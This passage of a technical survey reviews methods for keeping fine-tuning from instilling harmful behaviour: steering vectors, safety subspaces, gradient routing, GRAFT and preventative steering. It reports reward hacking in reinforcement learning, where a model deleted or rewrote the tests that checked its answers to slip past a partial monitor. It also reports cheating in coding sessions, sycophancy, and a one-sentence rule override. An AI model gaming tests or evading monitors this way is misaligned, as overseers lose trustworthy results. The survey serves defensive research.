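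Written rules worked about as well as steering and are much simpler to use. Meek and colleagues argue that rules are easier to defeat. When they added one sentence telling the model to disregard any rule that prevented it from passing the tests, most of the rules' benefit disappeared. They did not report how a steered model responds to the same sentence, so the claim that steering is more robust is plausible but untested.

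The hacking direction also reduced cheating somewhat outside programming. On 309 written tasks that invite cheating, steering with it lowered the cheating rate from 42% to 28%, and 1% of answers were degenerate, compared with 4% without steering. An optimized vector designed for these tasks lowered the cheating rate to 6%, but 11% of answers were degenerate. The researchers had to choose new steering strengths for these tasks, using 91 separate examples.

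Steering can do far more damage than this. Si and colleagues tested several steering methods on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In Mistral 7B, a vector meant to reduce sycophancy raised refusals of harmful requests from 67.5% to 79.0%, but the quality of the model's answers to open-ended questions fell from 8.2 to 1.7 out of 10. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test stayed at 55.6%, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the damage. A different method, meant to reduce bias, cut refusals in Llama 3.1 8B from 90.5% to 7.0%. Si and colleagues mostly used settings from earlier papers, so careful tuning for each model might have avoided some of these failures.

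## Can training be kept from writing harmful behavior into the weights?

Repairing a finished model can remove some of its abilities, and later fine-tuning can undo the repair. A developer could instead restrict how training changes the weights. Most such methods protect a behavior the model already has, usually its refusal of harmful requests, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless.

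These methods rely on a safety subspace, a small set of weight directions on which safe behavior depends. If training leaves the weights along those directions unchanged, the model should be able to learn a new task and keep refusing. This works only if safety depends on just a few directions and the model can learn useful tasks without changing the weights along them. There is some evidence for the first condition, but the second is disputed. In support of the first, *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that gradients from training on refusals lie in a low-rank subspace, and that the gradient from a single refusal example nearly spans it.

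Researchers also disagree about what to do with the subspace. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes Safe LoRA, which subtracts a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version. After LoRA training ends, Safe LoRA projects the new update onto the subspace given by that difference, wherever the update has drifted too far from it. Other methods keep updates out of the directions that matter for safety. These rules are opposites, but both assume that the chosen directions concern safety specifically.

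### AlignGuard-LoRA: a price on sensitive directions

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, introduced AlignGuard-LoRA, which discourages changes along sensitive directions without forbidding them. It measures sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix, the average product of the loss gradient with itself:

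$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla L\, \nabla L^\top\right]$$

A direction has a large value in $F$ if the loss tends to slope steeply along it. Das and colleagues give an example with two axes, where $F$ is 9 for the first and 1 for the second. A weight change $(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$ then adds this penalty to the loss:

$$\lVert F^{1/2}\Delta \rVert^2 = 9\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2$$

Suppose the new task only needs the two changes to add up to 1. Making the whole change along the first axis would give a penalty of 9. The penalty is smallest, at 0.9, when the change is 0.1 along the first axis and 0.9 along the second. A penalty on the total size of the update would weight the axes equally, so the best change would be 0.5 along each.

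In a real model, AlignGuard-LoRA picks out the directions with the largest values in $F$. It splits the LoRA update into the part along them, $\Delta W_A$, and the remainder, $\Delta W_T$, and trains on

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_A \lVert F^{1/2} \Delta W_A \rVert_F^2 + \lambda_T \lVert H^{1/2} \Delta W_T \rVert_F^2 + \lambda_{NC}\, C(\Delta W_A, \Delta W_T)$$

The matrix $H$ can weight the directions in the remainder, $C$ penalizes overlap between the two parts, and each $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty.

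Das and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on language tasks and tested it on 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe one-line prompts. Their method, AlignGuard-LoRA, reduced the loss of safe behavior by up to 50% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with similar task performance. This result comes from one model, and they acknowledge that it depends heavily on the penalty strengths.

The protected directions may also have little to do with safety, since Das and colleagues compute $F$ from the loss on the *new task*. As evidence of a link, they show that even small updates along the high-value directions made the model refuse fewer unsafe prompts. But updates along directions that strongly affect everything the model does would have the same effect.

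### Are the directions specific to safety?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the base weights from the aligned weights and applied SVD to the difference. They took the leading output directions as the candidate safety subspace.

They then fully fine-tuned one copy of each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and another on 4,000 harmful answers. From each finished update they kept only the part inside the candidate subspace, added it back to the aligned weights and tested the result. As controls, they used directions chosen at random from the same decomposition, and directions from a random matrix. GPT-4o-mini scored the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. The table gives results for the two largest models when the subspace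 contained half of the available directions:

| Model | Part of the update kept | Math accuracy after math training | Harmfulness after harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 20% | 1.74 |
| | Random half | 25% | 2.09 |
| | Leading half | 26% | 2.61 |
| | All | 30% | 3.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 74% | 1.30 |
| | Random half | 74% | 1.53 |
| | Leading half | 76% | 1.66 |
| | All | 81% | 2.12 |

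Measured by the sum of squared entries, the leading directions contained no more of either update than random ones. But they affected behavior more, whether the model was learning mathematics or harmful behavior. Averaged over the five models, the leading half preserved about 47% of the gain in mathematics and 54% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 33% and 32% for a random half. The advantage looks a little larger for harmfulness, but the gains in mathematics accuracy were so small that rounding could account for much of the difference.

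Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a strong effect. That would also explain why AlignGuard-LoRA's sensitive directions affected refusals.

Next, they trained the models on data that was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then tried to remove the harmfulness by deleting the part of the update that lay in the candidate subspace. Mathematical performance and harmfulness fell together. Deleting the leading directions reduced mathematical performance more sharply than deleting random ones, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate, so targeting the supposed safety directions worked slightly worse than choosing directions at random.

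General damage to the models doesn't explain these results. In two Qwen models, accuracy on a broad knowledge test changed by no more than about a percentage point, and refusals of harmless requests stayed at 6% or below. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, restricting the projection to one layer at a time didn't separate safety from mathematics either.

The candidate subspace might have been the wrong one, so the researchers also compared the updates directly. If safety had its own subspace, safety training and harmful training should both change it, in opposite directions. But the harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update, not the alignment update. This is weaker evidence than the projections, because the harmful and mathematics updates came from the same starting model and training settings, which could explain their similarity.

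### The search in activations

Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a safety subspace in activations. They ran one set of mathematics prompts and two sets of harmful prompts, each of 5,000 prompts, through the models and compared the leading activation directions. The directions from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics set.

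This result doesn't rule out a behavior direction, because the leading directions are the ones in which activations are largest. Suppose mathematics prompts produce the activations $(10, 1)$ and $(-10, 1)$, and harmful prompts produce $(10, -1)$ and $(-10, -1)$. The first coordinate is the leading direction for both sets, so their leading directions overlap completely. But the second coordinate separates the two sets perfectly, and a difference of means would find it.

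Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along particular directions can control refusals in a given model. They dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes only safety, which would let a developer protect that subspace without affecting other learning.

### The case for orthogonal safety updates

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion in October 2025. They trained chat models to refuse 4,000 jailbreak prompts, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning and no general-purpose data:

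| Model | Training | Successful jailbreaks | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| | Full | 0.1% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| | LoRA | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| | Full | 0.1% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| | LoRA | 0.5% | 53.5% | 45.6% |

LoRA gave most of the safety benefit while barely reducing other abilities. To explain this, Mou and colleagues compared the eight leading input directions of each update with those of the original matrix. The highest cosine similarities were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA updates for code and finance were more similar to the original weights than the safety update was, and they reduced general abilities more.

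The "nearly orthogonal" finding is less striking than it sounds, because even among random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, the largest of the thousands of similarities in such a comparison would be around 0.06. The comparison also covers only eight of the thousands of input directions that each original matrix uses. The more informative result is that full fine-tuning changed how the model responds along its main input directions.

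The two studies are compatible because Mou and colleagues compared safety updates with the original weights, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared them with updates from other tasks. Suppose the original matrix responds mainly to the input direction $(1, 0, 0)$, the safety update to $(0, 1, 0)$, and a later mathematics update to $(0, 0.8, 0.6)$. Both updates are perpendicular to the original direction, but their cosine similarity with each other is 0.8. The safety update would then leave the model's old abilities intact, but learning mathematics afterward could still disturb the safety training. Differences in method also matter, since Ponkshe and colleagues used full fine-tuning and compared output directions.

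LoRA doesn't reliably protect abilities either. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two chat models on 10,000 examples from a different safety dataset. Qwen's instruction-following score fell from 64.3% to 57.3% with full fine-tuning and to 51.4% with LoRA, and Llama showed the same pattern.

### When the constraint stays on during training

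Ponkshe and colleagues projected updates only after training had finished, so their results are only indirect evidence about constraints that apply throughout training. For example, suppose a model's output is $w_1 + w_2$, both weights start at zero, and the target output is 2. Gradient descent raises each weight to 1. Deleting the change to $w_1$ afterward leaves an output of 1, half of what the model learned. But if $w_1$ is held at zero during training, gradient descent raises $w_2$ to 2 and the model learns the task completely.

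Deleting directions after training therefore probably overstates how much a constraint would interfere with useful learning. It may also overstate how well the constraint would protect against harmful behavior, because that behavior could move to $w_2$ too. Settling this requires tests that apply the constraint from the start of training, such as Nadaf's test on the directions along which updates write a persona.

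Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, constrain what an update reads. They collect a layer's inputs $X$ while the original model refuses harmful prompts, and require that

$$\Delta W X \approx 0$$

so that the update has almost no effect on those inputs. At every training step, they project the gradient onto input directions that harmful prompts hardly use. Like a constraint on what an update writes, this doesn't stop training in earlier layers from changing the matrix's input, so they add a penalty that keeps selected activation features close to their original values on harmful prompts. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they report that the combination left the models less harmful than either constraint alone, with little loss of task accuracy.

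Another difficulty is that the important directions may change during training. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, define the protected subspace with a Fisher matrix computed on safe answers and prove that a training run can begin perpendicular to this subspace and still curve into it. For example, let $x$ and $y$ be the distances moved along a harmless direction and a protected one, and let the training loss be $-x - xy$. At the start, where $x = y = 0$, the gradient has no component along $y$. But once $x$ has grown, increasing $y$ also lowers the loss. After a short time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $t^2/2$. If the damage to safety is proportional to $y^2$, it grows as $t^4$, so training for twice as long does about sixteen times the damage.

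The proof concerns unconstrained training, although Springer and colleagues present the result as a flaw in existing defenses that project updates away from a safety subspace. In the example, projecting $y$ out of every update would keep it at zero. But a fixed projection can still fail if the directions that matter for safety rotate as the weights change.

Sun and colleagues provide some direct evidence on this, though they protect general abilities from safety training instead of the reverse. Their method computes gradients on a few hundred general-purpose examples and removes those directions from each safety gradient. They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B with DPO, measuring accuracy on difficult factual questions. The original model scored 3.33%, and ordinary safety training reduced this to 1.57%. Computing the projection only once gave 1.50%, while recomputing it every five steps gave 3.35%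 and also made the model safer. However, the fixed projection did better on a general knowledge test (74.9% versus 72.8%).

### How much task learning does protection cost?

The task and safety goals often conflict to some degree. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that their gradients pointed against each other in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. It removes the conflicting component from one of the two gradients, chosen at random each time so that the same goal isn't always compromised.

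In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues measured the trade-off between learning a task and preserving general alignment for seven methods. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and tried to make it give such advice only on medical questions. The methods could use about 300 examples of good behavior. Mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the medical task.

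Every method faced this kind of trade-off. The best results came from DPO and from an output-drift penalty like the one Kaczér and colleagues tested, applied here to the good examples. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods plotted. Azarbal and colleagues also tested a method that trains separate LoRA updates for alignment and for the task and pushes them to be orthogonal, but it did so poorly that they left it off their plots.

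In a second experiment, researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some of the training prompts, a user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, including on medical questions and capital cities. To prevent this, they provided examples of an assistant correcting people about capital cities.

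Gradient projection gave the best balance here. At each step, it removed the component of the task gradient that lay along the gradient for the correction examples, so the constraint was always up to date. The uncertainty is large even with six training runs per method. Safe LoRA did poorly again, and Azarbal and colleagues suggest a good reason: the difference between a chat model and its base model may capture refusals, but chat training probably increases sycophancy.

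The protection also depended on the subject of the examples. Only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on those problems. A developer who doesn't foresee where a behavior will spread may therefore choose examples that fail to prevent it there.

The safety side of the trade-off is hard to measure. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on several harmless tasks, including multiple-choice science questions. Some models then answered harmful requests with a single letter, and an automated safety judge rated many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. A constraint that only kept a model from overfitting to the answer format could therefore lower the measured rate of unsafe answers without preserving any refusals.

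## Can training store a behavior where it can later be deleted?

Removing a behavior from a finished model is hard partly because the developer has to find where training put it. The developer can instead choose the location before training by setting aside some of the model's weights. The developer lets examples of the unwanted behavior change only those weights, then deletes the weights after training. This method requires labeled training examples instead of a search through the finished model.

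*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea. The method multiplies gradients by masks that depend on the training example. A mask of 1 lets the example change a part of the network as usual, and a mask of 0 blocks that change. The whole network still processes the example, so the masks affect only which parts learn from it.

One experiment tested whether training could confine a model's knowledge of virology to a small set of MLP units. The 0.7-billion-parameter model was trained on web text, and the only labels were a list of 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine". On those tokens, the gradients in the first eight layers reached only 80 units of each MLP. After training, those 80 units were deleted from each of the eight layers.

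The deletion initially raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. To repair this damage, the researchers trained the model for 32 steps on web text. They then tried to bring the virology back by training on two examples of it. The loss on hazardous biology stayed 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. Leaving the 20 listed tokens out of the measurement barely changed the increase on hazardous biology (0.17), so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those tokens.

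Cloud and colleagues explain this spread from a few labels to a whole subject with an effect they call absorption. Suppose a model's output on virology text is $w_r + w_d$, where $w_r$ is a retained weight and $w_d$ is a deletable one. Both start at zero, and the target is 1. Labeled examples can change only $w_d$, so they raise it to 1. The error on a later unlabeled virology example is then already zero, so $w_r$ doesn't change. But if the unlabeled examples come first, each weight rises to 0.5, and deleting $w_d$ removes only half of what the model learned. Absorption therefore depends on the deletable weights learning the subject early.

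The same method can also control which direction in the activations represents a concept. In a smaller model, Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradients for the token "California" in every coordinate of the residual stream except one, across 13 layers. That coordinate came to represent California and, more weakly, Oregon, Colorado and Texas, which they had not labeled. Adding a number to it made the model write about California. So a developer can choose the direction for a behavior before training instead of computing it from examples afterward.

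### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It works as follows:

1. Set aside some weights in every layer. In the main experiment, these belonged to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units.
2. Sort the training text into three groups: text that a classifier confidently labels as harmful, text that it confidently labels as ordinary, and everything else.
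3. On harmful text, run the whole model and compute every gradient, then set the gradients of the retained weights to zero before the optimizer takes its step.
4. On ordinary text, switch off the deletable weights, so that the retained weights learn to work without them.
5. On everything else, train the whole model normally.
6. After training, set the deletable weights to zero.

The third group can be by far the largest. In the main experiment, it held 90% of the text that the classifier had not labeled harmful, including any harmful text the classifier had missed.

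Step 3 masks weight gradients, whereas Cloud and colleagues masked activation gradients. To see why this matters, suppose an MLP computes $m = \phi(W_1 x)$, where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, and then writes $y = W_2 m$ to the residual stream. The gradient of $W_2$ is $(\partial L/\partial y)\, m^\top$.

Setting $\partial L/\partial m$ to zero for a retained unit stops harmful text from changing that unit's weights in $W_1$. Harmful text can still change what the unit contributes to the layer's output, because the gradient for $W_2$ doesn't depend on $\partial L/\partial m$. For example, if the unit's activation is 2 and the gradient at an output is 0.5, the weight that connects them has a gradient of 1, with or without this mask. Masking the weight gradients directly prevents this, and Adam's rescaling preserves the mask, whereas it would not preserve a projection.

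Masking activation gradients also disrupts ordinary learning, because it stops the error signal from passing through the masked units to earlier layers. When Shilov and colleagues tried the original method on their main task, the final model performed only about as well as a model trained on filtered data did after 20% of its training.

### How it compares with filtering the data

An alternative is to filter the harmful text out of the training data. Shilov and colleagues compared the two approaches on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, using biology as a stand-in for harmful knowledge. They labeled the articles with Wikipedia's topic classifier. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

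The table gives knowledge loss in terms of training compute. A value of 95% means the model predicts text on a subject only as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% as much compute.

| Subject | Biology filter | Stricter filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

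The filters have negative values for general knowledge because the filtered models trained for the same number of steps, with other articles replacing the removed ones. Gradient masking lost about 5% of the compute. It removed slightly more biology than either filter and did less damage to related subjects than the stricter filter. But the simple biology filter removed most of the biology with much less damage to those subjects, so this test is fairly weak evidence for masking.

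The case for storing a behavior and deleting it later is much stronger when labels are missing. In another test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so 0.7% of the unlabeled text had leaked into the retained weights, compared with all of it under filtering. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

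Spanish is easy to isolate because it shares few words with English. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested harder subjects by giving an 800-million-parameter model a separate removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When only half of the data were labeled and the modules were removed, the model predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. With filtering, the model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Much of the ability that remained after the modules were removed is probably general language skill, because a model can predict much of a virology paper without knowing any virology.

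The advantage disappeared when the labels were complete. Roland and colleagues also trained a model without the sensitive subjects and then added a LoRA update for each subject, which worked about as well as their modules. Both approaches performed similarly to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, which supported the scaling experiments, says it has not tested the method at the scale of its leading models or applied it to any version of Claude.

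Deletion also holds up well against retraining. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on equal parts biology and other text until they predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. This took 350 steps after either gradient masking or strict filtering, and 325 after filtering biology alone. A model that was trained normally and then edited with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles a finished model's activations on a chosen subject, took only 50 steps.

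A generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly, so the researchers repeated the test against filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge was about level with the masked model's. The masked model still took about as long to relearn biology as the biology-filtered model. But its loss on biology fell faster at the start, which suggests that some of the forgetting was shallow.

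### Moving knowledge a model already has

These methods require control over training from the start. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to apply the idea to models that already contain the hazardous knowledge. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token.

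The REX method finds the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text activates most relative to general text. It copies them to make eight new experts and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text can update only the new experts and the router. The new experts are unavailable on general text, so the model has to process it with the old ones alone. Two extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and other text elsewhere. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies RMU to remove any hazardous knowledge that remains.

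The cleanup is essential. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%, the original Qwen model scored 83.2%. Deleting the new experts lowered this only to 62.9%, and the RMU cleanup then lowered it to 32.4%. When Jin and colleagues reattached the new experts to the cleaned model, it scored 80.8%. Training had evidently put the knowledge into the new experts without erasing most of it from the original ones. They observe that gradient masking keeps new hazardous knowledge out of the original experts but does not remove what was already there.

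REX did better than RMU alone when the models went through ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instructions, with life-science material left out:

| Treatment of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Hazardous biology before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| REX, fine-tuned without the new experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts attached, then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |

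The best result requires the developer to reattach the new experts, fine-tune, and delete them again before release. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so 63.0% is probably a better estimate of the result after a customer's own fine-tuning. That is well below 78.8%, but it's a large rebound for training data that contained no life science.

REX also removed some of the model's general knowledge. The model's score on a broad test fell from 82.4% to 77.2% before fine-tuning, with most of the loss in biology and health.

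### From knowledge to dispositions

Most of these tests concern knowledge of a subject. But the behaviors that worry developers during fine-tuning, such as sycophancy, are dispositions, or tendencies to act a certain way across many subjects. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to one disposition, reward hacking.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles in which the model could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. A monitor caught only one kind of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes. When they penalized the cheating it caught, the model learned to delete the test's rule against using a number twice, and did so in about 26% of its answers.

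Their method, GRAFT, keeps the reward unchanged, freezes the original model, and adds two sets of new MLP units, one to keep and one to delete. Answers that the monitor flags update only the deletable set, and all other answers update both. By the end of training, the full model cheated in up to 38% of its answers. Removing the deletable set lowered this to 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before the reinforcement learning, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before that training. When the researchers updated both sets on every answer and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the low rate depended on having flagged answers update only the deletable set.

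This doesn't show that absorption works for dispositions. The kinds of cheating the monitor missed never became common during training, probably because the full model was already earning its reward with the kind the monitor caught. In some smaller experiments, the undetected cheating occurred throughout training, and GRAFT still suppressed it. But in those experiments, Ward and colleagues also applied a penalty while training the retained units alone. They did not find the clear separation of gradients between the two sets that Shilov and colleagues found for Spanish, and they call their evidence for absorption weak.

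They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded programming sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, but only a fifth of those were labeled. When prompted to cheat after training, the GRAFT model cheated on none of 99 new tasks, while the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30%. One possible explanation is that the deletable units increased the tendency to cheat so much during training that the retained units learned to counteract it on honest examples. Without that prompt, the benefit was unclear, because models trained with most methods cheated less than about 5% of the time. The experiment used one training run per method.

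GRAFT can also delete part of the wanted skill, because training on honest answers updates both sets of units. It can also learn too little of that skill if the full model comes to cheat on every problem, because there are then no honest solutions to reward.

### What the labels have to separate

Gradient routing requires labels on at least part of the data that distinguish what the developer wants from what they don't. This is feasible when some examples show cheating and others don't, but much harder when every example teaches both wanted and unwanted behavior. In the fine-tuning data that Grant and colleagues used, every answer was both evil and in capital letters. Routing those answers to a set of weights and then deleting the weights would presumably remove the capitals along with the evil.

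A model can learn an undesirable behavior from training data that contains no examples of it to label. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, a model learned to confirm wrong answers even though every answer it confirmed during training was correct. No single example was sycophantic, so a monitor would have had no reason to flag any.

A disposition may also draw on structures that the model already has. Nadaf found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct could represent a reckless speaker before any harmful fine-tuning. If fine-tuning only has to make the model adopt that character more often, the deletable weights may learn little more than a switch that turns the character on. Deleting the switch could restore the original behavior but would leave the character in the retained weights, and later fine-tuning might need only a few examples to build another switch. The slow relearning of biology is therefore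 weak evidence about dispositions, because the retained weights in that experiment had learned very little biology.

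## Why can adding a harmful direction during training keep a model from learning it?

In preventative steering, the developer adds the unwanted trait's direction to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterward. Steering a model toward evil in this way can leave it less evil than it would otherwise be. Unlike gradient routing, the method doesn't need labeled training examples.

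Grant and colleagues studied this most closely in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They added the evil persona vector $v$ to the output of layer 20 of 28, at every token:

$$\tilde h = h + \varepsilon v$$

Later layers receive $\tilde h$ instead of $h$. The vector stays fixed while LoRA training runs as usual, in this case for three passes through 4,681 evil answers.

Steering at a strength of $\varepsilon = 2$ lowered the judge's average evil score from 91.7 to 33.3 out of 100, though 30% of the steered model's answers still scored 50 or more. On a milder set of evil answers, steering lowered the score from 34.3 to 1.3. A random vector of the same length barely helped, so the protection doesn't come from merely disturbing the model.

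The usual explanation is that the weights no longer need to supply the trait. Suppose the training answers call for 3 units of evil in the activations and the model starts with 0. Ordinary training makes the weights supply all 3. If the vector supplies 3, the weights have nothing to add, and the model is back at 0 once the vector is gone. If the vector supplies 5, the weights have to learn −2 to compensate, and the model ends up lower than it started. (Steering *away* from evil during training would have the opposite effect, giving the weights more to supply.)

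Measurements of the finished models are consistent with this explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the activations 5.7 units along the evil direction, while fine-tuning with the vector added moved them 7.0 units the opposite way, measured with the vector removed.

### How steering changes the gradient

Grant and colleagues measured the push that the training data exert on the trait as a cosine similarity:

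$$C = \cos\left(-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h},\; v\right)$$

Because training moves against the gradient, a positive value means that the data push the activations toward evil, and a negative value means that they push the activations away from it. Before any training, the average on the evil answers was 0.0122. Adding the vector flipped the sign, changing the average to −0.0214. Both numbers are small because the gradient has large components in many other directions.

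Adding a random vector during training also makes the model learn to counteract that vector. This doesn't help, because the data still push the model toward evil. Steering helps when the data would have moved the model along the chosen direction anyway.

To test whether the sign matters, the researchers removed the vector and edited the gradient directly, at every layer and every token. They forced its component along $v$ to reduce evil (+3 would become −3), forced it to increase evil (+3 would stay at +3), or deleted it (+3 would become 0). The table gives the evil scores after a single pass through the data, so they aren't comparable with the 33.3 above. The table also includes inoculation prompting, a related defense that asks for the bad behavior in the training prompts.

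| Defense | Gradient unedited | Forced to reduce evil | Forced to increase evil | Component deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Preventative steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

The direction affects what the model learns. Forcing the component along this direction to reduce evil almost completely stopped the model from learning the trait, while the same edit along a random direction had no effect. On ordinary, harmless training data, forcing the component upward produced an evil score of 97.7, although the answers became much less coherent.

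But deleting the component only lowered the score from 90.0 to 89.6. The model can evidently learn to be evil through other directions, much as the toy network learned to write along $e$ when training blocked $d$. So preventative steering can't work just by cancelling the push along $v$. A push in the opposite direction probably works because it offsets some of what the model learns through other directions.

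Deleting the component from steered training raised the score to 43.2, still less than half of the undefended score, so most of the protection came from other changes in the gradient. Those changes could be large, because by Grant and colleagues' figures at most about 8% of the change that the vector causes, measured by squared size, lies along $v$.

Forcing the gradient isn't a practical defense. When the researchers did it for three passes through the data, the model's answers became gibberish, because the edit kept pushing no matter how far the activations had already moved. With ordinary steering, the push away from evil fades as the weights compensate for the vector, from −0.0226 at the start of training to −0.0040 at the end. But the weights can only compensate for so much, and steering at a strength of 100 also produced gibberish.

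### Why a rising loss troubles the usual account

If the vector supplies the change needed to produce evil answers, the model should find those answers easier to predict, and the loss should fall. In Grant and colleagues' measurements, the loss fell only at low strengths, from 3.703 per token without the vector to a minimum near $\varepsilon = 0.75$, then rose to 3.968 at $\varepsilon = 2$. A random vector of the same length raised it about as much, to 3.938. Yet the protection kept improving as the loss rose, with evil scores falling from 63.3 at $\varepsilon = 1$ to 33.3 at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 2.8 at $\varepsilon = 9$.

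The rising loss and the reversed gradient turn out to be closely linked. Since steering adds the same $\varepsilon v$ at every token, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon} = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t} \cdot v$$

While the data call for more of $v$, raising $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss. Once the vector supplies too much, raising $\varepsilon$ increases the loss and training pushes back. In the earlier example, let the loss be $(a + \varepsilon - 3)^2/2$, where $a$ is what the weights supply, starting at 0:

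| Vector supplies | Loss | Push on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | +3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | −2 |
| 7 | 8 | −4 |

In the real model, the average cosine changed sign between strengths of 0.5 and 0.75, right beside the minimum of the loss.

So the usual account, that the weights have nothing left to learn, is literally true only near the steering strength with the lowest loss. Steering at that strength protects poorly because the model still learns evil through other directions. The strengths that work well overshoot this minimum, so a developer who chose the strength with the lowest loss would steer much too weakly.

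### Asking for the bad behavior instead

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, applied a similar idea through the prompt. When their training data contained code that cheats on tests, they added an instruction to cheat to every training prompt, then left it out when they evaluated the model. In four supervised fine-tuning settings, this method reduced the unwanted behavior without greatly weakening the skill they wanted to teach. Prompts that elicited more of the behavior from the model before fine-tuning were generally better at preventing the model from learning it, which suggests that a model has less to learn when the prompt already produces the behavior. They regard preventative steering as a variant of the same technique.

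Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, put both methods in one formula. Suppose training maximizes a reward $r$ and penalizes drift from the starting model $\pi_0$, with $\beta$ setting the size of the penalty. The best possible model is then

$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

If training on a reward would make overconfident answers four times as likely, but a prompt or steering vector already does so, training doesn't need to make them any more likely. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by altering 5% of the training data to teach traits such as overconfidence. Steering and inoculation prompts both substantially reduced the traits.

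The shared formula describes where training should end up, but the two methods get there differently. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, inoculation prompts lowered the loss to 3.358, as the usual account predicts. The prompts moved the cosine between the gradient and the evil direction to about zero (0.0023) without reversing its sign, and deleting the gradient's component along that direction did not weaken their protection.

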